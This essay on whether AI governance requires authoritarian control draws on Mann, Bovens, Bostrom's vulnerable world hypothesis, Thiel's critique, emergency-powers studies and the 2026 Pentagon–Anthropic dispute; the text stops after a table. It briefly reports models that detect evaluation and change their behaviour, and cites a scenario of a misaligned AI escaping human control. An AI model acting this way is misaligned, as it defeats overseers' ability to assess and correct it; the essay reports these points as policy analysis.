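# Does governing AI require authoritarian control? The argument and the case for accountable, democratic oversight

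## Strong oversight, authoritarian control and what separates them

AI oversight is the power to inspect, license, restrict or halt the development or use of artificial intelligence. A ministry, a court, an independent regulator or an international agency may hold this power, and companies exercise some of it over their own products. Many people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous want governments to have more of this power. Some of their opponents argue that oversight strong enough to make AI safe would require mass surveillance, power in very few hands or even a world state. Defenders answer that strong oversight can be narrow in scope and shared among several bodies, and that courts and the public can contest its use.

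Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it to set its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the trained model to answer queries or do tasks. Training and inference both use compute, or processing power, which analysts count in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) or in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Oversight could therefore fall on a small number of companies, on the owners of large stocks of chips or on everybody with a computer, and the threat to political freedom depends a good deal on which of these groups it covers.

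### Three readings of the claim

The statement that governing AI requires authoritarian control has at least three readings:

- necessity: oversight strong enough to work is always authoritarian;
- tendency: strong oversight may start out accountable, but it tends to become authoritarian;
- degree: strong oversight costs people some liberty, whoever runs it.

To refute the claim that authoritarian control is necessary, a critic needs only one case of oversight that worked while the people under it could question, overrule and remove the overseers. But the case has to match the claim. A well-run food or aviation regulator disproves the broad claim that strong oversight is always authoritarian. It doesn't disprove the narrower claim that governing AI requires authoritarian control, because a defender can reply that a food regulator may miss some bad kitchens, while an AI regulator must not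 fail even once. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument for preventive surveillance relies on a standard of this kind.) To answer the narrower claim, a critic needs a case with a comparably demanding standard, or a design that could plausibly meet one. A design is weaker evidence because nobody has tried it yet.

The same counterexample barely weakens the tendency reading, just as one healthy old smoker barely weakens the link between smoking and cancer. Refuting a tendency requires comparing many bodies with strong powers to similar bodies with weaker powers, and counting how often each kind escaped control and over how many years. Such comparisons are hard to do fairly because scandals leave records and inquiries, while an agency that stays within its limits for forty years attracts little attention.

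If the claim is only that oversight reduces freedom to some degree, it is close to irrefutable. A licence requirement takes away the freedom to act without a licence, so the only counterexample would be a scheme under which nobody lost any freedom. Accepting the claim also commits nobody to much, since speed limits reduce freedom too. The open questions are how much freedom is lost, who loses it, and what people would lose without the oversight.

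### Authoritarian control, centralisation and democracy

Authoritarian control is rule by people whom the governed cannot effectively question, overrule or remove. Centralisation means placing decisions in one body. The two often occur together, but each has existed without the other.

Wartime Britain was centralised without being authoritarian. Ministers in London rationed food and directed labour, but Parliament forced out one prime minister in 1940 and voters removed his successor in 1945. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, judged that this participatory state mobilised its society for the war more fully than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did. Britain did become less free and less democratic during the war. Parliament postponed the general election until the fighting in Europe was over, and ministers interned people without trial.

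Imperial Rome shows the opposite combination, despotic rule that was not very centralised. The emperor's powers were in principle almost unlimited, but Mann estimated that even a Roman army could march no more than about 100 miles without outside supplies. Beyond that distance the centre had to bargain with local allies, and in practice emperors ruled through local notables.

Democracy is harder to define. *What authoritarianism is ... and is not* (Glasius, 2018) surveys the standard definitions. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as a free competition for votes. The political scientist Robert Dahl added freedom of expression, access to information and freedom of association. Philippe Schmitter and Terry Karl emphasised that citizens hold their rulers to account in public, through elected representatives. The last definition, based on accountability, is the most useful for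 judging an oversight body, because most regulators in every country are unelected.

An elected government can still exercise power in an authoritarian way. From 2002 to 2008 the American Central Intelligence Agency led a programme of secret detention and interrogation abroad, and the elected administration responsible for it kept it secret even from members of the intelligence committees in Congress. Glasius uses the case to shift attention from authoritarian regimes to authoritarian practices. She defines an authoritarian practice as a pattern of actions that sabotages accountability to people over whom a political actor has control, by disabling their access to information or their voice. A mere lack of accountability does not qualify, since it may result from poor capacity or poor institutional design. By this definition, a new AI agency with weak reporting requirements needs reform but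 is not authoritarian for that reason alone. It would be behaving in an authoritarian way if it hid its orders from parliament.

Glasius also distinguishes authoritarian practices from illiberal ones, which she defines as organised infringements of individual autonomy and dignity. The two often occur together but do different harm, and the distinction is useful for thinking about AI. If a parliament openly voted to let inspectors read every user's chatbot conversations, and could repeal the law the next year, the scheme would be illiberal but still accountable. A secret committee that decided which companies might train large models could be authoritarian without reading anyone's messages.

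The word "control" also causes confusion, because people use it for control of both machines and populations. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper adds that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Worries about authoritarianism concern the public losing control of the regulator, which might happen even while the regulator keeps firm control of AI models.

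### Two kinds of state power

In his article, the sociologist Mann distinguished two senses in which a state can be strong. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups", meaning businesses, churches, movements and other groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory.

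Mann's image for despotic power is a Red Queen who shouts "off with his head" and sees it done, provided the victim is at hand. Once people were out of her sight, she had trouble getting at them. Modern democracies have the opposite profile. Their officials tax income at source, store a great deal of information about everyone and can enforce a decision within the day almost anywhere. Yet their politicians cannot openly kill or expropriate their enemies; when that happens, people speak of a coup. Combining high and low levels of each power gives four types of state:

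| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states, which governed through magnates, clergy and towns | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: the Assyrian, Persian and Roman empires | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended towards it |

These are ideal types, which real states only approximate. Mann called a state "bureaucratic" if it had a high capacity to organise but could not set its own goals, because groups outside it set them.

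Effective AI oversight needs infrastructural power. Inspectors have to know where a large training run is taking place, get into the building, understand what they find and enforce an order. None of this gives them permission to act without negotiation, so the claim that governing AI requires authoritarian control needs the extra premise that, with AI, only rulers who answer to nobody can have this capacity.

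Mann gives more support to the tendency reading. He thought infrastructural and despotic power were analytically independent but probably related in practice. In his view, more infrastructural power means more binding rules, which make despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal minorities, more likely. He also described how despotism grows when a society gives centralised functions to the state because they are useful, then loses control over them. *Mann, war, and cyberspace (2018)*, an article on the United States, adds that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime.

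Mann's long historical comparison, however, suggests that greater state capacity does not reliably produce despotism. Infrastructural power grew over the millennia, while despotic power rose and fell without any general trend. It is uncertain how far this pattern applies to AI. Despotic states in agrarian societies could not keep their inventions to themselves. For example, literacy first strengthened the bureaucracies of Mesopotamia, but later spread to traders and village priests, whose power came to rival that of the empires. Mann was unsure whether this still happened in industrial societies, where a state might be able to keep what it acquired, and said he had no solution to offer.

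### What accountability requires

Accountability is usually proposed as the safeguard that keeps a capable state from becoming despotic, but the word is vague in politics. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that it had come to resemble a dustbin full of good intentions. He defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

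The relationship has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and why. The two then debate, and the forum can challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a dismissal, bad publicity or a veto that blocks or amends its decision. The forum need not impose a penalty each time, but for Bovens the possibility has to exist, because without it the actor is only supplying information.

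Suppose a food-safety inspector finds rat droppings in a restaurant kitchen and orders the owner to close that afternoon. The order takes effect at once, and the police will enforce it if necessary. The inspector has to give the owner written reasons, which supply the information. The debate takes place when the owner appeals to a tribunal, whose members ask why the inspector looked at only one storeroom and whether a warning would have been enough. The tribunal can then confirm, shorten or cancel the order, and may make the inspector's agency pay compensation.

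If the inspector didn't have to give written reasons, the tribunal would have little to examine. If the inspector gave reasons but the tribunal couldn't cancel the closure, the hearing would change nothing for the owner. In both cases the inspector could close a kitchen as fast as before but would barely be accountable for it, which is why the strength of a power is by itself a poor sign of authoritarian control.

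The appeal protects the owner against an inspector who is too harsh, but does nothing for diners if the inspector takes a bribe and leaves the kitchen open. Diners need some other forum, and Bovens lists five kinds: political (parliaments and voters), legal (courts), administrative (auditors and ombudsmen), professional (peers) and social (interest groups and the public). Accountability in Bovens's sense mostly comes after the fact, which suits orders to stop better than decisions to allow. A restaurant can reopen once the tribunal cancels a mistaken order, and a developer could likewise resume a training run that a regulator had wrongly halted, though with some loss. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

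Bovens excluded transparency and participation from his definition of accountability. Transparency helps a forum, but publishing documents does not oblige anyone to answer questions about them. Participation gives affected people a say before a decision is made, but it lacks justification, judgement and consequences. An accountability arrangement may also serve one purpose and fail another. Courts can be good at preventing abuse of power while giving voters no control over policy. Bovens thought the European Union's independent agencies had moved in that direction, because judges and anti-fraud investigators watched them increasingly closely while their link to elected bodies remained very indirect.

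Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's three stages to arrangements that already govern AI and rated the American Food and Drug Administration highest. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with AI components by early 2025. It publishes summaries of its decisions, faces questions from advisory committees and Congress, and can order recalls or withdraw a product's authorisation. COMPAS, a program that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was among those rated weak. Trade secrecy blocks the information stage, and neither the developer nor the court system has to justify the program's errors before any regular forum. Although these are one analyst's ratings, the Food and Drug Administration is a fair counterexample to the sweeping form of the necessity claim, since it can take an AI product off the market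 and has to answer for doing so.

The example of the authorised devices is a weaker answer to people worried about frontier models. Most of these devices do one narrow task, and reviewers can still check how well they do it. Rost notes that some recent general-purpose models detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that full access to their parameters and training records does not solve the problem. This weakens both layers of oversight. A regulator that cannot tell what a model would do has little reliable information to give a parliament, which then has no good way to judge whether the regulator was too strict or too lax.

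## Bostrom's argument for preventive surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument for oversight that must not fail even once. It compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. So far most of the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings and moderate harms). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

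Bostrom's main thought experiment supposes that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make an atomic bomb. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined case, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have warned his colleagues without spreading the idea. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but some of the banned scientists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom expects that the loss of a few cities would have led to informer networks, frequent police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the other one law and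 order collapses.

### The argument step by step

By "devastation" he means an event that kills at least 15% of the world's population, or more than halves global GDP for over a decade. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Technological development will continue, and people cannot un-invent what they have discovered.
2. At some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the vulnerable world hypothesis.
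3. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security is at stake. And motives vary widely, so that a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few "the apocalyptic residual".
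4. Four things could stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing (stopping harmful acts before they happen) and effective global governance.
5. Restricting technology and changing motives offer only limited protection.
6. A general ability to survive black balls therefore requires both preventive policing and global governance.
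7. So there is a reason to strengthen both, and its weight is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom regards step 2 as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Step 6 is about a *general* ability to protect against inventions that nobody has yet foreseen. A society that already knows which technology threatens it might manage with something narrower.

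### Four types of vulnerability

How much policing a technology calls for depends on how it would cause the damage. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): a few powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do so. An example would be a nuclear arms race in which only the side that strikes first survives.
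- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who are well coordinated and mean no harm go ahead and cause a disaster by accident. The name refers to a hypothetical physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter.

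Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, shows how experts can overlook a risk. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use to count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, one successful group would be enough to devastate civilization.

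### Why the other remedies fall short

Halting all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. He does support slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, a policy known as differential technological development. This can delay the danger but can't remove it if attack stays easier than defence.

Changing motives doesn't help much against Type-1 threats either. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require, and he treats each tenfold range of possible numbers as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers covers only about 0.3 of one such range (0.3 is roughly the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the plausible numbers span three to six ranges, the risk falls by 5% to 10%.

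Bostrom also considers narrower measures. Secrecy fails once other people make the same discovery, and deterrence fails against people who don't care whether they are caught. He calls controls on materials, instruments and infrastructure "a great way to mitigate" some threats, but says they don't work when the ingredients are everywhere or are needed in too many parts of the economy.

That leaves preventive policing, which addresses Type-1 threats from individuals, and global governance, which addresses Type-2a threats from states. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help against Type-2a threats. It might even make them worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. For most Type-2b problems, ordinary enforcement after the fact would be enough if states could agree on the rules, because it is tolerable for a few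 polluters to escape it. A Type-1 pathogen would require both preventive policing and global governance, since one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer over an audio link or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the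 officers for abuse. Bostrom made the name "freedom tag" sound Orwellian on purpose, as a reminder of how else such a system could be used.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year, which he does not forecast. For 8 billion people, that would be $1.12 trillion a year. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime, provided it worked as intended.

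Some of his variants are milder. In one, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tag. In another, the software would send an anonymised feed to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would see the original only if at least 10 voted for further investigation.

Bostrom endorses something more limited than the panopticon, which readers often mistake for his proposal. He says his analysis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh, and he does not judge whether they do. He accepts that such powers could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people timid. A captured world government might also end political progress for good. He advises starting with partial measures, such as tracking key biotechnology equipment and checking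 the backgrounds of some laboratory staff.

However, Bostrom thinks it might be too late to start building a surveillance system once a threat has appeared, because there could be only days or hours of warning. One option is to build the system early and keep it on standby. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests designs that require several independent parties to consent before the system operates. Even so, he says some net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats.

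Bostrom's argument does not strictly require authoritarian control, since a freedom tag that voters had approved and could repeal would be illiberal but still accountable. But the argument also allows unaccountable rule. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

### How the number of actors changes the answer

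The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that any of the world's 8 billion people could cause a catastrophe, and that 1 in 10 million wants to. That makes 800 would-be attackers. A police force that stopped 99% of them would miss 8. To bring the expected number of successful attackers down to 0.1, it would have to stop 99.9875%.

If only 100 data-centre operators could cause the catastrophe, but each had a 1% chance of defecting, the expected number of defectors would be 1. Inspectors who caught 99% of defectors would reduce that to 0.01. The table's last column gives the detection rate needed to keep the expected number of successes to 0.1. The middle row covers a case where only a million specialists have the capability and are no more malicious than anyone else.

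| Who has the capability | Expected attackers | Left if 99% are stopped | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people, 1 in 10 million willing | 800 | 8 | 99.9875% |
| 1 million specialists, 1 in 10 million willing | 0.1 | 0.001 | None |
| 100 operators, 1 in 100 willing | 1 | 0.01 | 90% |

Each operator in this example is 100,000 times more likely to attack than an ordinary member of the public, yet the operators are far easier to police because there are so few of them. Inspectors could watch them at work without watching anyone else.

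The example assumes fewer undeterrable people than Bostrom does. He finds it plausible that the undeterrable residual includes more than 1 person in a million, or over 8,000 people, which would raise the required detection rate above 99.998%. The example also ignores the size of each attack. If each successful attack destroyed one city, 8 successes would be horrific but would kill far fewer people than his threshold of 15% of the world's population. If each released a pathogen that could kill billions, even an expected 0.1 successes would be alarming, since it means about a 1 in 10 chance that somebody succeeds.

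Bostrom's argument therefore depends heavily on his concession about materials. If a dangerous technology requires something scarce, a government can control the scarce thing and leave most people alone. This is true of real nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that the American weapon designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb would need little beyond plutonium, high explosives and items from a hardware shop. Because plutonium is hard to make and subject to international controls, governments do not have to monitor hardware shops.

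AI has a comparable bottleneck: training the most capable models takes large stocks of chips, which governments could monitor. That bottleneck disappears if a dangerous open-weight model runs on ordinary hardware, because anyone could copy the model, just as anyone could copy the recipe in the "easy nukes" scenario.

### Which type of vulnerability is AI?

The Type-1 reading gives the most support to mass surveillance. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology and finds that AI has far lower barriers to entry and spreads faster, so treaty-style controls may be too slow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that surveillance technologies might prevent harm in a world where governments regulate lightly and many people have access to advanced AI, and raises the question of how to limit their abuse. One idea is to have AI systems do the monitoring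 and then wipe their memories, so that no official builds up a file on everyone.

Yet wide access to a model doesn't by itself give everyone the means of mass destruction. Someone who got instructions for a pathogen from a chatbot would still need biological materials and equipment. Bostrom himself suggests having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. This control would work whether the instructions came from an AI model or a textbook, but it would help much less against purely digital attacks, which require no laboratory.

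When Bostrom mentions advanced AI as a danger in its own right, he classes it as Type-2a. He describes a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. The dangerous actors are a few companies and governments with ordinary motives. Putting cameras on the public would not slow such a race, but an enforceable agreement among the competitors might, and inspectors could check compliance at their premises.

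The risk of accidents looks like a Type-0 vulnerability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a future "state of vulnerability" in which a highly capable AI system has enough access and resources to escape human control. Misalignment (the system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or a malfunction could then cause a disaster without anyone acting maliciously. But Bostrom's strict definition of Type-0 requires that the developers would have gone ahead even if they had been properly coordinated. If they knew about the danger and continued because they feared rivals, the case is Type-2a again. In both cases, the remedies are testing and restraint by developers, and monitoring the public would not reveal a hidden fault in a model.

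AI could also fit Type-2b if each company gains by handing a few more decisions to AI systems, until people have given away more control than anyone intended. Ordinary regulation of companies could deal with much of that.

AI may also move from one type to another. Bostrom points out that a black-ball technology might at first require specialised equipment, in which case screening a small group of experts could work for several years. On this view, the case for watching everyone depends on a forecast that catastrophic capabilities will become cheap and widespread before defences or controls on other ingredients catch up. A regulator who accepts this forecast might still reasonably begin with developers, since what they release affects how soon those capabilities spread.

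### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's defenders complain that critics treat a conditional claim as a recommendation. Ćirković, though wary of surveillance, takes Bostrom's side on this in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He reads the proposed measures as proportional to the threat, so that only an unlucky world would need something like the panopticon. This reading is right, but Bostrom's summary is easy to misread. There Bostrom writes flatly that a general capacity to deal with easy-to-use black balls "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

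The defence also makes the argument less useful to anyone who thinks AI requires authoritarian control. By definition, a Type-1 technology makes devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. The conclusion that ordinary policing is inadequate therefore follows largely from the assumption that AI is such a technology. That assumption needs evidence about AI, which the urn metaphor can't provide.

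Ćirković, an astronomer, adds two "modest proposals" that he believes would not create tools for totalitarian rule. One is to map the space of possible technologies in advance, so that people can leave the black balls in the urn. He compares this to the work of a good mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part of a car because he understands how the main groups of parts fit together. But a map showing the black balls would also help anyone looking for one, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself produce dangerous information. Someone would still have to enforce a ban on the research marked as dangerous. For AI, the map might be most useful as an early warning that a capability was about to become easy to copy.

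His other proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks radicalises a significant part of that group. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. On this view, expanding surveillance could start a vicious circle in which repression makes more people willing to attack and the state responds with more repression.

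The circle is plausible, but a fictional character is weak evidence of how large the effect is. In the worked example, surveillance that stopped 99% of attackers would have to multiply their number a hundredfold before it stopped reducing successful attacks. A tenfold increase would still leave 80 successes instead of 8, so the effect could matter a great deal without making surveillance futile. Bostrom also estimates that halving the residual would remove only a small part of the risk, which weakens the proposal to reduce radicalisation. Reducing radicalisation is still worth doing, because it restricts liberty very little and might reduce the number of smaller attacks.

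Supporters of fast, unrestricted innovation reject preventive surveillance altogether. They argue that most dangerous inventions have antidotes, such as vaccines and protective equipment for engineered viruses, and that having more inventors makes it likelier that an antidote will arrive in time. Faster progress would also shorten the gap between a threat and its remedy. If the pace of invention doubled, a ten-year gap would become five years.

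This reply is weak because an antidote has to be deployed as well as invented. One person can release a virus once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. New threats would also arrive twice as fast. Total exposure falls only if the number of dangerous inventions is finite and the world is safe after the last one, as the optimists assume.

Their argument about governments is stronger. States routinely subsidise farming and fossil fuels in ways that harm the public, so a state with the power to prevent a catastrophe won't necessarily use it well. A surveillance state would have reasons to suppress its opponents and to keep dangerous weapons for itself. This is a serious objection to the panopticon, where a captured government could do almost unlimited harm. It is a weaker objection to licensing a few large developers, because a captured licensing office can do less damage and courts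 can overturn its decisions.

Nielsen takes the danger more seriously than the optimists do but wants to keep liberal institutions. He describes a contrasting "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which civilisation is extremely unlikely, even without stronger policing, to reach a capability that makes its extinction nearly inevitable. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range and thinks people's positions on it explain much of their disagreement about superintelligence. He adds that whether a dangerous recipe exists depends partly on conditions that people can change. For example, a virus that would cause a pandemic in one population may not do so in another with better immunity.

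He suggests redesigning markets and other liberal institutions to make protective technology more profitable than dangerous technology, perhaps by taxing AI companies for the harms they cause, like a carbon tax. A tax could work on companies with profits to lose, which are the main actors in the Type-2a version of the AI problem. It would not deter a person who wanted to cause a catastrophe and already had a copy of the model.

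## How powers to oversee AI could be abused

Some opponents of AI oversight argue, without relying on Bostrom's premises, that officials will use safety powers for other purposes, even if the powers start small and no inspector ever looks at a private citizen's data. This is the tendency reading of the claim that governing AI requires authoritarian control, so a single regulator that used its powers properly would not refute it.

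Powers to oversee AI could be abused in four ways. Fear of a catastrophe could lead the public to accept emergency powers that outlast the emergency. Officials could use vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" to punish models they dislike. Regulated companies or politicians could capture the regulator, so that it served them instead of the public. A government that controlled a decisive technology could become very hard to remove.

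### Fear and emergency powers

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has made the best-known argument that fear of catastrophe leads to unchecked power, and he makes it in religious terms. In an interview the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he speculated that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He developed the idea in four lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 and in two essays with Sam Wolfe for the journal *First Things*. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he named Bostrom, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

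The argument doesn't depend on the theology. In secular terms, it has five steps:

1. Since 1945, people have had reason to fear that technology could destroy civilisation.
2. People who are frightened enough will accept controls they would otherwise refuse.
3. Controls on a technology such as AI work only if they cover the whole world. Thiel thinks that stopping anyone from programming a dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere".
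4. A world government would have no rivals and its subjects could not emigrate, so nothing would check its power.
5. People overlook this danger because they see world government as the solution to the other dangers.

Thiel concludes that people should worry about both catastrophe and a world state, but much more about a world state, because hardly anyone worries about it. Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. Bostrom, whom Thiel criticises by name, had also discussed the danger of a world state.

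Step 3 is the weakest because it is essentially Bostrom's conclusion, which holds only if a great many people could cause a catastrophe with AI. If the dangerous work requires a few large data centres, they could be inspected by a national regulator, which would still face courts, elections and foreign competitors. Step 2 doesn't depend on step 3, because frightened voters could also give too much power to a national government.

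Thiel accepts that some new technologies are dangerous, but he thinks halting them is more dangerous because people in a society without growth would fight over fixed resources and drift towards autocracy. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he regards AI as the only promising way to avoid stagnation. But he says little about which powers over AI would be acceptable, and *Reason* reports that he refused to give his audience a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist.

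Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. This is a reason to check Thiel's premises carefully, but it doesn't show that any of them is false. Supporters of regulation can have financial motives too, since a large AI company may welcome licensing rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. An article in New Humanist acknowledges that Thiel's investments make his warning easy to dismiss, but still takes seriously the possibility that fear will lead democracies to suspend freedoms. Lichtenberg's better objection to the religious version of Thiel's warning is that people who regard regulators as servants of the Antichrist can't discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed.

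### What happens to democracies in emergencies

Some statistical evidence supports Thiel's second step. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year (an invented number), about 8 in 100 would erode in a year under emergency rule.

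It is hard to tell how much of the difference emergency powers cause. In *Autocratization by Decree*, a later version of the study, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) explain that these powers could do harm by letting a leader bypass democratic constraints while appearing to obey the constitution. But a crisis usually comes before the declaration, as Peltz notes in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, and a war or an attempted coup could damage a democracy whatever powers its government used. A leader who already planned to dismantle democracy would also be more likely to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse.

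Case studies show more clearly how powers outlast their original purpose. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* covers South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency rules. From 2015 it governed under successive states of emergency over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. These often gave it powers unrelated to the crisis. Turkey's state of emergency lasted only from 2016 to 2018, but in that time the government pushed through a presidential constitution that still lets President Erdoğan rule by decree.

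Democracy had declined substantially in all five countries, so these cases can't show how often emergencies lead to decline. The institute itself says many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down.

Formal emergency powers may not be the main danger. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorist attacks could weaken a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics hostile to democratic competition. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If the same is true of AI, a permanent agency with an ordinary budget deserves at least as much scrutiny as a declared emergency.

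None of these studies measured what happens when a government creates a technology regulator. Emergency powers often let a government rule by decree or arrest its critics, while the power to halt a training run allows neither. The evidence is therefore a good reason not to govern AI through general emergency powers, but a much weaker reason to oppose a licensing law.

### Vague terms and disfavoured models

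A law against catastrophic AI risk addresses a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet, so legislators can't define it from past cases. They may choose a broad term and let officials decide which models it covers. A developer can't easily prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe, so officials could find grounds to block almost any model. They could be strict with a company that criticised the government and lenient with its competitors. Other developers might then avoid criticising the government for fear of the same treatment.

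The commentator Brian Chau fears a crackdown of this kind. His *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* attacks a 2023 paper on regulating frontier models because, in his reading, its authors admit that harm is hard to define or prove and rely on the mere possibility of harm. Two of those authors, Anderljung and Korinek, later described their aims in milder terms. Their *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) called for strong oversight, transparent reporting and risk management for the most advanced systems.

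Chau's article doesn't support its title. He concedes that the plan targets AI and hardware companies, not ordinary users. He also writes that it would work "if not stopped by legislators, voters, or courts". If they can stop it, the people being governed can still overrule officials, so the plan is not authoritarian control. Chau replies that determined officials won't let the wording of the law stop them. American courts spent much of 2026 on a dispute that tests this claim, in which officials used a broad security term against an AI company.

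### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Its head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept such a term, and the company refused a day before the deadline, according to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

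President Trump and Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordering every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the administrative record behind these actions as "slim". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic products removed within 180 days.

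The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| View of the government's motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | A response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
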